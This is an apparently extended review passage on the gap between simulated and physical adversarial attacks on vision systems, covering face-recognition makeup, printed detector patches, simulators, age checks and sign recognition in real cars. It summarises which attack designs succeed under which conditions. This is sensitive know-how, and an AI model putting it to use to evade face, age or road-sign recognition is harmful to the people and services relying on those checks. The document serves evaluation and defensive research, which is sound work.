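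The study can't show how much of the gap is due to the paint, because the generated images and the real photographs show different people. The volunteers' photographs were sharp and evenly lit, and the researchers set the models' thresholds on the day using unpainted faces. Paint moved the similarity scores towards the threshold but often not past it. Error without paint was about 0.5% in both sets, but the scores may not have been equally far from the threshold. The team could isolate the effect of the paint by using the editor to add it to the volunteers' own unpainted photographs.

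In the corridor experiment, Guetta and colleagues attacked a model with nearly the same design as IResNet100 but different training data. Everyday makeup stopped that model from recognising people in 97% of the frames where it otherwise would have, while bold painted chevrons made IResNet100 err in only 5% of comparisons. One likely reason is that the makeup was designed for each person, while every volunteer wore the same chevrons. Another is that the corridor system already missed half of the frames, so many of those it did recognise were probably close to the threshold. A poor camera can therefore make a physical attack look almost as strong as its simulation.

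Several of the painted volunteers also reported, though only informally, that Face ID would no longer unlock their phones. Borsukiewicz and colleagues suggest that this is because phones use a stricter threshold, which would make it easier to avoid recognition.

### Colour, light and the camera

Researchers have measured the causes of the gap between digital and physical results more closely with patches than with faces, because a patch stays the same from one test to the next. Colour is one of the clearest causes. In *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* (2025), object detectors had an average confidence of 0.97 without a patch. Digitally added patches lowered it to 0.66, but printed ones only to 0.90, so less than a quarter of the effect survived. On average, 99.34% of the pixels differed between the digital and the printed patch, though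 this figure doesn't measure how much they differed. Pixel values also varied from moment to moment under controlled conditions, so a camera would not record even a perfect print consistently.

*TRAP* (2026), a study of attacks on robot-control models, attributes the same kind of loss to the combined effects of the printer, the camera and the lighting. An experiment has to change these factors one at a time to separate their effects.

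*Breaking the Illusion* (Schack, Petrovic and Saukh, 2024) tested the same attack digitally and physically using one indoor scene. The scene contained six objects, including a bottle, a tennis racket and a picture of a person. A patch printed on ordinary paper was meant to stop the YOLOv3 detector from finding them. The researchers changed the patch's size and rotation and the room's lighting, then tried to reproduce each change digitally. They scored the detector by mean average precision, which falls as the attack gets stronger.

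Changing the patch's size or rotation had similar effects in the digital and physical tests. Larger patches worked better, and the patch stayed much more effective at some rotations than others. The digital patch was consistently stronger than the physical one.

Changes in light affected the digital and printed patches differently. The digital patch worked at every brightness, but when bright light overexposed the picture, the printed one stopped working and the detector did as well as it did with no patch. Under one colour of light, the detector scored 0.40 in the real scene and 0.14 in the digital version, so the simulation made the attack look far stronger than it was. The researchers had trained a small neural network to find the digital settings that gave the closest match, so carelessly chosen settings don't explain the difference. They point out that a surface's material and texture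 affect how it reflects light, which a digital change of colour does not reproduce.

The researchers used inexpensive webcams and fixed the exposure so that they could study overexposure. A camera that adjusts its exposure automatically might have behaved differently. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (2026) cites earlier work in which differences in cameras' image processing strongly affected how reliably a patch worked. A gap between digital and physical results measured with one camera may therefore not hold for another.

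In *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026) printed and scanned a chart of 216 colours to find out which colours their printer could produce. They then compared, in simulation, patches limited to those colours with patches that used a standard digital set. The printable colours made the attack stronger against three of six models of one type and weaker against several other models. The researchers tested two explanations, that printable colours are duller and that there are fewer of them, and the results supported neither. A simulation that assumes generic colours can therefore overestimate or underestimate an attack's strength.

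### Angle and distance

When a camera is farther away, each pixel covers a larger part of the patch and averages its colours, so fine detail is lost. In simulations by Shrestha and colleagues, a patch on a vehicle's roof succeeded against one model in 69.1% of cases from the lowest range of altitudes and 3.6% from the highest. It also worked best from directly overhead and never worked from the most slanted angles. A single success rate for such a patch is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the mix of distances and angles tested.

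Time of day mattered much less in the same simulations, with success rates between 10.8% and 17.4%. The researchers infer that viewing geometry matters more than lighting. But this result comes from simulated lighting, and Schack and colleagues found that digital changes in light were a poor guide to real ones, so the simulator may understate the effect of light.

Bagley, Meakin and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters*, designed a systematic physical test of how distance and angle affect patches. They object that most physical tests show isolated successes or use video in which too many things change at once. In a laboratory with controlled lighting, a screen displays each patch in front of a life-size cardboard cut-out of a celebrity. A camera records from 2 to 9 metres away and from a range of horizontal and vertical angles. The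 team used six cut-outs, with a blank screen and a patch of random noise as controls.

The patches lost strength with distance, but the controls showed that the detector also became less sure of the cut-outs without a patch, so the raw scores mix two effects. The results were also erratic, with sudden spikes at some distances. The expected pattern, in which attacks are strongest when the camera faces them directly, held only roughly. The researchers suspect that lighting and losses in the camera caused these irregularities. If results vary this much in a laboratory, a test at one distance could easily be misleading.

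The new patches beat an older design in the digital test and at most of the distances and angles in the laboratory. This is reasonable evidence that digital and physical tests rank these designs in the same order. However, the laboratory test used a screen, which left out the effects of printing, and a flat cut-out, which left out the folds of clothing and the movement of a body. When the team tested real people in harder situations, both kinds of patch failed in most of the positions.

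### Mistakes in application

Some attacks fail because people can't wear them as simulated. *Physical Adversarial Attacks vs The Sim-to-Real Gap*, a blog post from Two Six Technologies, describes two attempts to hide a person from an object detector with coloured tape. Both designs worked in simulation and failed in photographs. In the first, the simulation showed every piece of tape facing the camera, but real tape followed the curves of the body and fell into shadow. In the second, the researcher put the tape on stiffer materials, which did not stay in place or keep facing the camera.

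The post is useful mainly because it describes failures, but it gives no number of trials and shows only a few pictures, so readers can't tell how often such attacks fail. Its explanation is plausible but untested, because the researcher did not correct the angles and the shadows separately to see which mattered.

Small mistakes in painting a pattern may matter little for most models. Borsukiewicz and colleagues made ten digital copies of each pattern with small changes to its colour, width and angle. The average accuracy changed by less than one percentage point for most models, but by 4.3 points for IResNet100. Yet the painted chevrons lost almost three quarters of their effect. Either the painters' mistakes were larger than the simulated ones, or most of the loss came from something else, such as the shape of a real face or the quality of the photographs.

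These causes do not all apply to an age check. The user looks straight into a phone at close range, so angle and distance should matter less than they do for a camera in a corridor or in the air. Poor application is more of a concern, because a badly fitted beard may look unlike anything in the model's training data. We also can't assume that large, bold changes will work as well physically as they do digitally, since the simulation greatly overstated the effect of the painted stripes and chevrons. None of these paired experiments tested an age estimator.

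### When a physical test is too small

Shrestha and colleagues also tried their patch outside the simulator, and it failed. They printed it, attached it to two die-cast model cars and photographed 24 pairs of scenes, with and without the patch. The attack did not succeed in any of the 21 pairs photographed at a distance equivalent to the simulated altitudes.

Zero successes do not mean a success rate of zero. If n independent trials all fail, the highest success rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence is

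p_max = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

The upper limit for 21 trials is 13.3%. The researchers compared the physical results with a simulated rate of 12.1%, just below that limit. They rightly conclude that they detected no transfer to the physical world but also did not show a gap between the simulated and physical rates.

The evidence is even weaker than this calculation suggests. The 21 pairs came from seven poses, and photographs of the same pose are not independent. If each pose counts as one trial, the limit rises to 35%. The physical test also used an object detector, and the raw simulated success rates against detectors ranged from 2.9% to 6.8%. At a true rate of 5%, there is about a one in three chance that 21 independent trials would all fail.

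The only physical success was among the three pairs that the team had excluded because the camera was too close. This is consistent with the simulation, where the patch was strongest at short range, but one success is too few to estimate a success rate. Shrestha and colleagues note that two other studies of overhead cameras, including *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, found physical attacks weaker than digital ones. Those findings make a real gap between digital and physical results more likely here, though its size is unknown.

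Their simulations also show why an attack needs a control, such as an ordinary patch of the same size. Against detectors, between half and nine tenths of the raw success rate came from simply having an object on the roof. Against one detector, the optimised patch succeeded in 5.3% of cases and an ordinary patch in 4.9%. Without this control, a study could report a gap between digital and physical success rates that both have little to do with the attack.

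In *When Robots Obey the Patch*, Lu, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested patches against models that turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements. The main results have columns headed "simulated" and "physical", but both come from tests in a simulator. For the "physical" column, the team designed the patch with a model trained on footage of real robots. Against one model, the patch cut the rate of completed tasks from 98.25% to 5.75% in the "simulated" column and to 40.25% in the "physical" column. These figures compare two ways of designing a patch, not performance in simulation and the real world.

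The trial with a real robot was much smaller. The robot attempted three tasks three times each with the patch in view and failed every time. By the same formula, nine independent failures are compatible with a true completion rate of up to 28%. The paper shows pictures of the robot succeeding without the patch but gives no success rate for those runs, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

Lu and colleagues suggest two reasons why physical attacks are harder. Real footage contains more clutter, blur and distortion than simulated footage, and a real robot's smoothed movements can partly compensate for a bad decision by the model. Only the first could explain the difference between the columns, because no real robot moved in the tests behind either column.

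### Missing failures and missing people

Researchers are more likely to publish attacks that work, so the published gap between digital and physical results is probably smaller than the true one. Two Six Technologies says its two failures are not in its forthcoming paper, which uses a different approach. Bagley and colleagues physically tested their patches against detectors they had not used to design the patches, and say only that the results "were not good enough to be reported". They report the digital results of those tests in a table in the same paper.

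For example, suppose that ten attacks each succeed 80% of the time in simulation, but in physical trials three succeed 60% of the time and the other seven succeed 5% of the time. If only the first three are published, the gap between simulated and physical success rates appears to be 20 percentage points. Across all ten, the average physical success rate is 21.5%, so the gap is 58.5 points.

Some papers report physical success without enough detail to measure the gap between digital and physical success rates. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) says that its attack "consistently achieves high attack success rates" in real scenes, but it gives detailed scores for the digital tests and only example pictures for the physical ones. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition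 Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that its attacks, designed with an image generator, succeeded in 83.3% of physical tests on average, across different distances, angles, lighting conditions and signs. This shows that generated attacks can still work when captured by a camera, but measuring the gap also requires the digital success rate of the same designs.

Selection can also make the gap look larger than it is for a typical attack. Researchers usually try many designs on a computer and build the best ones. The best design is often one that happens to suit the simulator, so it will tend to do worse physically than it did in simulation. This may be part of the reason why the editor overstated the effect of the chevrons more than that of the other two patterns that Borsukiewicz and colleagues painted. The chevrons were the strongest of all the patterns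 they tried in the editor. Testing a random sample of the digital designs, including weak ones, would avoid both kinds of bias.

Few people take part in these experiments. The two larger face studies had 20 volunteers each, and *From Pixels to Reality* (2026), which tested patches displayed on a phone against face recognition, had five. Recording thousands of frames does not make up for having so few people, because results tend to be similar across frames of the same person. A study with 20 people can detect a large average effect but reveals little about differences between groups.

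Two recent face studies, *Ghost Attack* (2026) and *Intentional Electromagnetic Interference Attacks on Facial Recognition* (2026), photographed existing face images on a laptop screen rather than live volunteers, partly to make the tests easier to repeat. *Ghost Attack* argues that living subjects would not have changed its conclusions, because the systems matched the faces on the screen well and rarely rejected the unaltered ones as fakes. This is good evidence that the screen did not disturb normal recognition, but weaker evidence about the attack, which might look different on a face that has depth, moves and reflects the light of the room.

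## Simulators and benchmarks checked against real images

Many physical tests are one-off demonstrations, in which a team builds an attack, chooses a room and a camera, and reports how often the attack worked there. A benchmark is a fixed set of scenes and scoring rules that different teams can reuse to test every attack and model under the same conditions. It can also include thousands of trials instead of dozens, but these are usually simulated, so the results can be very precise for the benchmark's own images and still be wrong for real ones.

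*APRICOT* (2019) is a collection of photographs of real scenes containing printed patches designed to make object detectors report things that are not there. It has 1,011 photographs of 60 patches, or about 17 of each, according to *Segment and Complete* (2021), which added exact outlines of the patches. Researchers cannot use these photographs to test new patches or to see the existing ones from other angles.

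### Four ways to simulate an attack

| Method | What is real | What testers can vary | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paste a patch into a photograph | The scene | The patch, its position and its size | The patch may not match the object's angle or the light |
| Fit the patch to the scene's geometry and light | The scene | The patch | There is only one view of each scene, and the light is approximate |
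| Render a virtual world | Only the model under test | Almost everything, including weather and camera position | The world may not resemble any real place |
| Reconstruct a real scene from many photographs | The scene, approximately | The patch and the camera position | Errors in the reconstruction can change the result |

In all four, the patch itself is digital. They therefore leave out the losses from printing unless the testers model those separately.

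### Traffic signs in street photographs

Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues (2023), in *REAP*, fitted digital patches to 14,651 traffic signs in 8,433 street photographs. For the geometry, their software traces each sign's outline, works out its shape and finds reference points such as corners. These points determine how a flat patch on the sign would look from the camera's position. The researchers checked all the results by eye and corrected the errors. For the light, they adjust the patch by

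P′ = αP + β,

where P stands for the patch's original pixel values, α for contrast and β for brightness. They estimate β from the darker pixels of the real sign and α from the spread between its darker and lighter pixels. On a sign in deep shade, the patch becomes darker and loses contrast, as the sign has.

To check how realistic this looks, the team photographed 11 signs in four scenes, with and without a real patch. They then added the patch digitally to each of the 44 photographs without one and compared the result with the matching photograph of the real patch. Their full perspective method placed the patch's corners about a third more accurately than only moving and resizing the patch. The best versions of the three lighting methods had nearly equal colour errors. The team chose its settings using the same 44 pairs, so the errors on new photographs could be slightly larger.

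The REAP paper also builds a simpler simulation of the kind used in earlier papers. This simulation places one standard picture of each sign on random street backgrounds and rotates it by up to 15 degrees. The paper compares it with REAP-S, a version of the REAP benchmark that groups the signs into 11 classes by shape and size. The table gives attack success rates for three object detectors, before and after adversarial training (training on attacked images). The rates count only signs that the detector recognised without the patch.

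| Detector | Small patch, simple simulation | Small patch, REAP-S | Large patches, simple simulation | Large patches, REAP-S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 73.1% | 39.2% | 99.6% | 82.0% |
| YOLOF | 88.6% | 38.9% | 100.0% | 86.1% |
| DINO | 56.9% | 28.0% | 96.4% | 83.5% |
| Faster R-CNN, adversarially trained | 43.9% | 5.1% | 98.8% | 53.6% |
| YOLOF, adversarially trained | 73.4% | 12.7% | 98.9% | 64.3% |
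| DINO, adversarially trained | 22.6% | 0.1% | 52.7% | 4.3% |

The simple simulation gave the higher rate in all 18 comparisons, including those with a medium-sized patch, by 13 to 61 percentage points. The two simulations therefore disagree on the level of the rates, and no single correction would fix this. Halving the simple simulation's rates would be about right for a small patch against undefended Faster R-CNN, but the adversarially trained version would need a much larger reduction.

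A simulator can match a model's error rate on images without attacks and still be badly wrong about attacks. Without a patch, Faster R-CNN missed 19.8% of signs in the simple simulation and 20.2% in REAP-S, and the other detectors' figures were similarly close.

Hingun and colleagues conclude that success in the simple simulation does not predict success under realistic conditions. They plotted the two rates for each class of sign and found no clear relation between the orders. The orders of the detectors, averaged over the signs, agree rather better. The usual measure is the rank correlation

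ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where n is the number of detectors and d the difference between a detector's two ranks. For the small patch, the squared differences add up to 10, so ρ = 1 − 60/210, or 0.71. It is 0.77 for the medium patch and 0.66 for the large ones. With only six detectors, though, a correlation has to reach about 0.89 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation at the usual 5% level. The simple simulation also ranked the three patch sizes correctly, which is not much of an achievement.

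The two sets of rates come from different patches, because the team designed each set of patches in the simulation that then scored it, but this difference cannot explain the gap. The team also tested patches designed in the simple simulation on REAP-S. Against the adversarially trained Faster R-CNN, small patches of this kind succeeded 43.9% of the time in the simple simulation and 2.7% in REAP-S.

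Much of the gap seems to come from lighting. Removing the lighting adjustment raised attack success by 23 points against YOLOF and 14 against Faster R-CNN, while simplifying the geometry had a much smaller effect. Without the adjustment, a patch on a shaded sign appears at full brightness, which makes it more conspicuous to the detector than a real patch would be.

However, REAP's "realistic conditions" are themselves simulated. The published check compares only corners and colours across 44 pairs of photographs, although the same pairs could have been used to test the detectors on each real patch and its digital copy. *AdvScene* (Yuan and Zhang, 2026) lists REAP with *APRICOT* among benchmarks that provide physical evidence, but REAP applies simulated patches to images of real streets. REAP is probably closer to reality than the simple simulation because it accounts for more of what a camera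 would record. Its exact rates could still be too high, because it leaves out printing, or too low, because an attacker might put more effort into the design than the researchers did.

### A three-dimensional face simulator

Yang, Dong and colleagues (2022), in *Controllable Evaluation and Generation of Physical Adversarial Patch on Face Recognition*, built a simulator for patches that people wear on their faces. It reconstructs a three-dimensional face from one photograph, adds the patch to the surface and renders the face in different poses and lighting. The team made 188 images of each of 200 people, 37,600 in all. They say such a simulator must let testers control the conditions, produce realistic images and give results consistent with physical ones. They report that their simulator can approximate physical results well.

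For the physical check, five volunteers wore printed glasses and tried to pass for another person to one face recognition model, CosFace. The team compared glasses designed with an existing method to glasses designed with its own new method.

| Condition that varied | Existing method, real faces | New method, real faces |
|---|---|---|
| Head tilting up and down | 42.4% | 64.6% |
| Head turning left and right | 53.5% | 69.4% |
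| Light | 57.7% | 72.4% |

The new method also did better in the simulator, but two methods would be ranked the same way in both tests by chance half the time. The paper gives only averages for the five volunteers, and even a win on all five would happen by chance one time in 32. The three conditions also came in the same order in both tests, with tilting the hardest for the attacker, which is some further support for the simulator.

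The physical result is still useful because the researchers designed the new glasses with the same simulator that later scored them. A good simulated score could have meant only that the design suited the software, but the advantage on real faces makes that less likely.

The paper does not show that simulated and physical success rates match. It gives no simulated rates for the five volunteers and does not say which model the team used to design the volunteers' glasses. If the team used CosFace itself, the most comparable simulated rates, from one of the two photograph collections, are 69% to 99%, which is 23 to 41 points above the physical rates for the same methods and conditions. If the team used one of the other two models, the simulated rates against CosFace are lower than the physical rates in every condition. In either case, "approximates well" describes the ranking of the two methods,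 not their success rates.

### Virtual streets

*PADetBench* (Lian, Pan and colleagues, 2024) runs its tests entirely in CARLA, a driving simulator built on a game engine. It covers 23 attacks on the detection of vehicles, people and traffic signs, with over 8,000 evaluations using 48 object detectors. In the main tests, each attack appears in 7,200 images that combine ten kinds of weather with different places, distances and angles. The images for different attacks differ only in the pattern on the object. This is hardly possible in real trials, because the sun moves between photographs.

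Because of the scale, the team found differences that a small test would miss. Some attacks on vehicle detection cut the share of vehicles found by more than 70%, while most attacks on person detection cut the share of people found by less than 20%. The most accurate detectors were not always the most resistant to attack.

Some of these attacks look weaker when compared with a random-noise control. Faster R-CNN's average precision, a score that falls as detection gets worse, was 0.77 on clean vehicles and 0.38 on vehicles covered with random noise. Across eight designed patterns, it ranged from 0.14 to 0.61, and four of the eight lowered it less than the noise did. The benchmark's attack success rate compares each pattern only with the clean vehicle, so it includes the drop in detection that any odd-looking surface would cause.

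Lian and colleagues show how realistic their images are by asking readers to pick out the simulated pictures from a set, then revealing that all of them are simulated. This shows that the pictures look convincing to people, but it doesn't test whether a detector would make the same errors on photographs of real vehicles with the same patterns.

The team also investigated why attacks did worse in the benchmark than in their original papers. Several attacks became more effective against one detector when the team removed night, bad weather and long distances, so the mix of conditions explains at least part of the difference. But a simulator with the wrong success rates would probably show the same improvement, because attacks usually work better when they are clearly visible.

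*Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks* (2026) tested a design from CARLA on a physical 1:18 scale model of a vehicle. The attack succeeded in 66% to 73% of physical tests, depending on the type of model under attack, which was less than in the simulator. The researchers attribute the decline mainly to differences between the virtual and physical scenes. They did not test this by rebuilding the physical scenes in the simulator, but propose doing so in future work.

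### Reconstructed scenes

Yuan and Zhang made the most informative check by comparing simulated and physical results from matching camera positions. They photographed seven objects, including road signs, a laptop and a book, from many angles and used the photographs to reconstruct each scene as a cloud of small coloured blobs, which software can render from new positions. They added a digital patch to the reconstruction, attached a printed copy to the real object and photographed it again, with about 305 images per scene. For each photograph, they estimated the camera's position and rendered the reconstruction from there.

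The researchers also tested a patch that software reshaped to fit the camera's position and pasted over the same reconstructed background. One image classifier labeled all the pictures, and an attack succeeded if the classifier gave the wrong label the researchers had chosen.

| Distance | Viewing angle | Real photographs | Reconstructed scene | Pasted patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 m | Under 15° | 62.6% | 58.6% | 50.0% |
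| Under 1 m | 15–45° | 30.2% | 31.7% | 57.7% |
| Under 1 m | Over 45° | 0.2% | 0.0% | 59.9% |
| 1–3 m | Under 15° | 60.7% | 63.7% | 44.5% |
| 1–3 m | 15–45° | 49.0% | 53.4% | 47.2% |
| 1–3 m | Over 45° | 66.9% | 61.6% | 55.6% |
| Over 3 m | Under 15° | 24.7% | 42.2% | 13.9% |
| Over 3 m | 15–45° | 20.2% | 34.8% | 8.3% |
| All images | All angles | 45.3% | 46.0% | 51.7% |

Yuan and Zhang summarise this as 99.30% consistency for the reconstruction and 93.54% for the pasted patch. Their measure is 100% minus the difference between the predicted and real overall success rates, so errors in opposite directions cancel out. The pasted patch scores 93.54% even though it predicts 60% success in one group of images where the real attack almost never worked. The absolute error, averaged over the eight groups, is about 6 percentage points for the reconstruction and 19 for the pasted patch.

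The reconstruction is still far more accurate than the pasted patch. Within three metres, its error never exceeds 5.3 points. Its ranking of the eight viewing conditions is also much closer to that of the photographs, with a rank correlation of 0.86, against 0.07 for the pasted patch. Both methods used the same patch and background, so the advantage comes from attaching the patch properly to the surface. A real patch shrinks to a narrow strip when seen from the side, while the pasted one remains too visible to the classifier.

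Beyond three metres, the reconstruction overstates success by a factor of 1.7 at both angles. The researchers suggest that small errors matter more when the object fills fewer pixels. They sensibly rely mainly on the near and middle distances in later experiments, but they chose this range after seeing the results, so new scenes would be needed to confirm it.

The small overall gap of 0.7 points is also less certain than it looks. The roughly 2,100 images show only seven objects. If we treat each scene as one observation, the 95% confidence interval for the average gap is

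average gap ± t × s / √n,

where n is the number of scenes, s the standard deviation of the gap between scenes, and t about 2.45 for seven scenes. The paper doesn't report s. If it were 10 points, the margin would be about 9 points either way. The odd result at one to three metres, where the attack worked best at steep angles, may also reflect which of the seven objects the team happened to photograph there.

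After the check, the team applied the method to 87 further scenes, with other classifiers, object detectors and kinds of attack. In 28 of these scenes, a camera on a car recorded roadside signs, many of them presumably more than three metres away. The physical check used one classifier and one kind of attack, so the accuracy measured there may not hold for these scenes.

### When the order changes with distance

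*AdvReal* (Huang, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reports results for six designs of patterned clothing, meant to hide a person from an object detector, in both simulated images and photographs. The paper's aim was to propose a new attack rather than validate a simulator, but its tables allow a rough comparison. The simulated people stand one to four metres from the camera at random angles. The photographs show real people at two, three and four metres, with about 37 photographs for each design and distance.

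One design succeeded in 69% of the simulated images. In good light, it succeeded in 97% of photographs at two metres, 82% at three and 21% at four. A study that reported only the average of these three rates, 67%, would find that the simulated and real success rates agreed closely, even though the simulated rate was 28 percentage points too low at two metres and 48 points too high at four.

The order of the designs also depended on the distance. The strongest design in simulation ranked first at four metres, second at three and third at two. The rank correlation with the simulation was about 0.5 at two and three metres and 0.8 at four. The weakest design in simulation was also the weakest at every distance, so the simulation is probably more reliable for screening out poor designs than for picking the best one. The comparison doesn't match angles or individual people, and it covers only one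 detector.

### What a validation study should report

A validation study tests whether a simulator predicts the results of real trials. The most important part is a set of matched trials that repeat the same attack on the same people or objects, from the same camera positions, both in simulation and physically, with a control for each. Realistic images are useful, but pixel errors and people's impressions cannot replace comparing the classifier's outputs on simulated and real images.

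The study should also report how often the real and simulated versions of an image give the same result. If an attack succeeds on half of the real images and half of the simulated ones, the successes could involve exactly the same images or entirely different ones. Yuan and Zhang had the matched pairs to calculate this agreement but report only the success rates for each group.

Uncertainty should depend on the number of people or scenes, not on the number of frames. Suppose that each volunteer takes one real and one simulated trial, and that the results differ for 30% of volunteers. If about half of these differences go each way, the 95% margin of error for the gap is roughly

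1.96 × √(0.30 / n),

which is 48 points for five volunteers and 24 for 20. Reaching a margin of 10 points takes about 115.

A simulator's results can also vary with choices that seem unimportant. Shrestha and colleagues limited their patches to three random sets of colours that were similar in number, lightness and strength. The simulated success rate ranged from 3.5% to 13.6% across the sets, so a study that tried only one would have missed this variation.

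A study that checks a simulator against real images should report separately how closely the scores match and how closely the rankings match. It should also say what it ranked, since a simulator that orders viewing angles correctly may not order models or attacks correctly, and rank enough items for the order to be informative. Good overall agreement can still hide an important exception. In *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025), defences that did well on digital images generally also did well on 540 physical frames. But one of the strongest digital defences fell behind many others on the physical frames because it often mistook people for patches.

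Finally, the study should name the attacks, models and conditions it covers, and test any correction on new cases. For an age check, a team could photograph volunteers with and without a false beard, then use an image editor to add a similar beard to each bare-faced photograph. Comparing these images, along with a null edit, would show how closely the edited beard matches the physical one in its effect on the estimated age. The volunteers would probably be adults, because physical tests with children are difficult. Good agreement on a 20-year-old's face would be encouraging, but a false beard may look much less natural on a 14-year-old, and the editor may not reproduce that difference.

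## Tests of deployed systems

Even a simulator that matched real photographs perfectly would predict only a model's score. A product turns that score into a decision, often after combining many frames, checking for signs of a fake and asking for other evidence. These steps can stop an attack that fools the model, though some give the attacker extra chances. The most useful tests of complete products concern online age checks and cars that read road signs, and the two sets of results seem to conflict.

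### What a product adds to a model

A car approaching a road sign captures it in many frames. Tracking software keeps a detection for a short time, typically under three seconds, so that the car doesn't lose the sign when the detector misses a few frames. Some cars keep a detected sign in memory until they have driven past it. An attack can therefore fool the detector in most frames and still fail against the car.

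An age check has to establish that the face on camera is the user's own. Liveness detection relies on signs such as blinking, small movements or the way skin reflects light. ISO/IEC 30107-3, the international standard for measuring how well systems detect presentation attacks, defines one error rate for attacks accepted as genuine and another for genuine users rejected as attacks. Vendors can usually lower one rate by raising the other, so a claim to stop 98% of attacks means little without the share of genuine users rejected.

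Laboratories certify products against this standard, starting with tests that use photographs. The head of the age-check company Yoti, quoted in Biometric Update's *Facial age estimation spoof, VPN bypass claims called into question*, says the laboratory iBeta requires a product to detect every photograph for its Level 1 confirmation. By the formula for small physical tests, a product that misses none of 100 independent attempts could still have a true miss rate of up to 3%, and the result applies only to the kinds of attack that the laboratory tried.

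If an age estimate is too close to the threshold, many services also ask for other evidence, such as an identity document, a bank record or a parent's confirmation. Whether this helps depends on how the product combines the checks. If users must pass every check, their chance of getting through is at most their chance of passing the hardest one, but if they can choose which check to take, it is at least their chance of passing the easiest.

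### Laboratory attacks on four cars

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested four 2023 and 2024 car models from best-selling brands in the United States. Two of the cars could display stop signs and three could display speed limits, including one that could display both. The team put printed stickers on signs to keep the cars from detecting the signs.

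Wang and colleagues took the stickers from three attacks published between 2018 and 2022. They chose attacks that had already worked physically against models other than the one used to design them. Such transfer attacks are the realistic case for cars, because manufacturers keep their models secret. None of the earlier teams had released their code, so Wang and colleagues rebuilt the attacks. Under the original conditions, the rebuilt versions succeeded 60.5%, 84.5% and 98.7% of the time, compared with 63.5%, 60.5% and 98.8% in the original papers. Errors in rebuilding the attacks are therefore unlikely to explain the results on the cars.

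The team designed each attack on two public detectors. This produced six stickers for each type of sign and 30 combinations of sticker, sign and car. They tested each combination three times by driving past the sign on the roof of an empty car park. The cars displayed every sign that had no sticker. Two of the 30 combinations fooled the car all three times and the rest never did, for an average success rate of 6.67%. The original papers had reported an average of 51.6% for transfer attacks.

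Both successes were against the stop-sign function of the same car. One of them used the attack with the lowest published transfer rate, 18.9%. The attack with the highest, 89.8%, worked on none of the cars, although its inventors had reported success against an unnamed commercial vehicle. Two successes are too few to re-rank the attacks, but the published rates were a poor guide to which attack would work.

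The researchers also ran each combination only three times. No successes in three independent runs is compatible with a true success rate of up to 63%, and three successes with a rate as low as 37%, so the paper's description of the two working attacks as "highly reliable" is too strong. The researchers argue that more runs would probably give the same results, because the car has many chances to detect the sign in each run. The overall finding is much better supported, since all 84 runs of the other 28 combinations failed.

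They also estimate that the results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. This figure counts every car sold by five brands. The team tested cars from only four of those brands, one model from each, so "at least" is hard to justify.

### How memory changes the success rate

Most of the published transfer rates are calculated per frame or per short stretch of road, while the rates from tests on cars are calculated per complete drive past a sign. This difference explains part of the fall from 51.6% to 6.67%.

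To test the cars' memory, Wang and colleagues parked each car, showed it a sign for one to three seconds, hid the sign for up to a minute and then drove past the place where it had stood. Three of the four cars had kept the sign in memory. To hide a sign from these cars, an attacker has to succeed at every moment when the car could store it, whereas making them detect a sign that isn't there takes only one success.

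Suppose that a car can detect a sign from distance d, travels at speed v and needs time t to store a detection. It then has about m = d / (vt) chances to store the sign. If the attack succeeds with probability x at each chance, and the chances are independent, the success rates for the whole drive are

hiding a sign: xᵐ

making a false sign appear: 1 − (1 − x)ᵐ.

If x is 50% and there are five chances, hiding succeeds 3.1% of the time and a false sign appears 96.9% of the time. A tester who averaged over frames would report 50% for both.

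The researchers applied a version of this formula, in which x varies with distance, to printed stop signs that they recorded outdoors. The detectors in this part were research models.

| Hiding attack | Detector tested | Average success over frames | Estimated success over a whole drive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | The one used to design it | 56.8% | 6.6% |
| 2019 | The one used to design it | 87.1% | 45.1% |
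| 2022 | The one used to design it | 47.5% | 5.2% |
| 2018 | Six others, averaged | 42.6% | 14.5% |
| 2019 | Six others, averaged | 38.9% | 12.4% |
| 2022 | Six others, averaged | 35.7% | 11.0% |

Memory can change how attacks rank as well as how often they succeed. Measured by frames, the 2018 attack did better against the detector it was designed against than against the six others, but measured by whole drives it did worse. In one stretch of the approach it fooled that detector in only 10% of frames, and a single weak stretch is enough to reveal the sign. The 2019 paper proposed both a hiding attack and an attack that creates false signs. Against the detector used in the design, the hiding attack succeeded in about three times as many frames as the false-sign attack, but the false-sign attack had the higher success rate over a whole drive, 87.6% compared with 45.1%. A refinement to another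 false-sign attack raised its average success rate across frames by 22 percentage points, but its rate over a whole drive by less than two points.

The exact percentages depend heavily on t, which the researchers did not measure. They know only that one second is enough, so they averaged over values from 0.05 seconds to one second. A car travelling at 30 miles per hour that can detect a sign from 30 metres has about two chances if t is one second and 45 if it is 0.05 seconds. An attack that succeeds 90% of the time at each chance would hide the sign on 79% of drives in the first case and 1% in the second. The results at successive moments are also not independent, because a sticker that works at one distance will usually work slightly closer too. Ignoring this makes the estimates for hiding attacks too low.

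The tests on the real cars may also have been unusually hard for the attacker. For safety, the team drove at five miles per hour, which gives a car about 13 seconds to detect a sign from 30 metres, compared with just over two seconds at 30 miles per hour. If t is one second, the attack that hides a sign on 79% of drives at 30 miles per hour hides it on only 24% at five. Blur and vibration at normal speeds could make the attack stronger or weaker, so the net effect of the slow driving is unknown.

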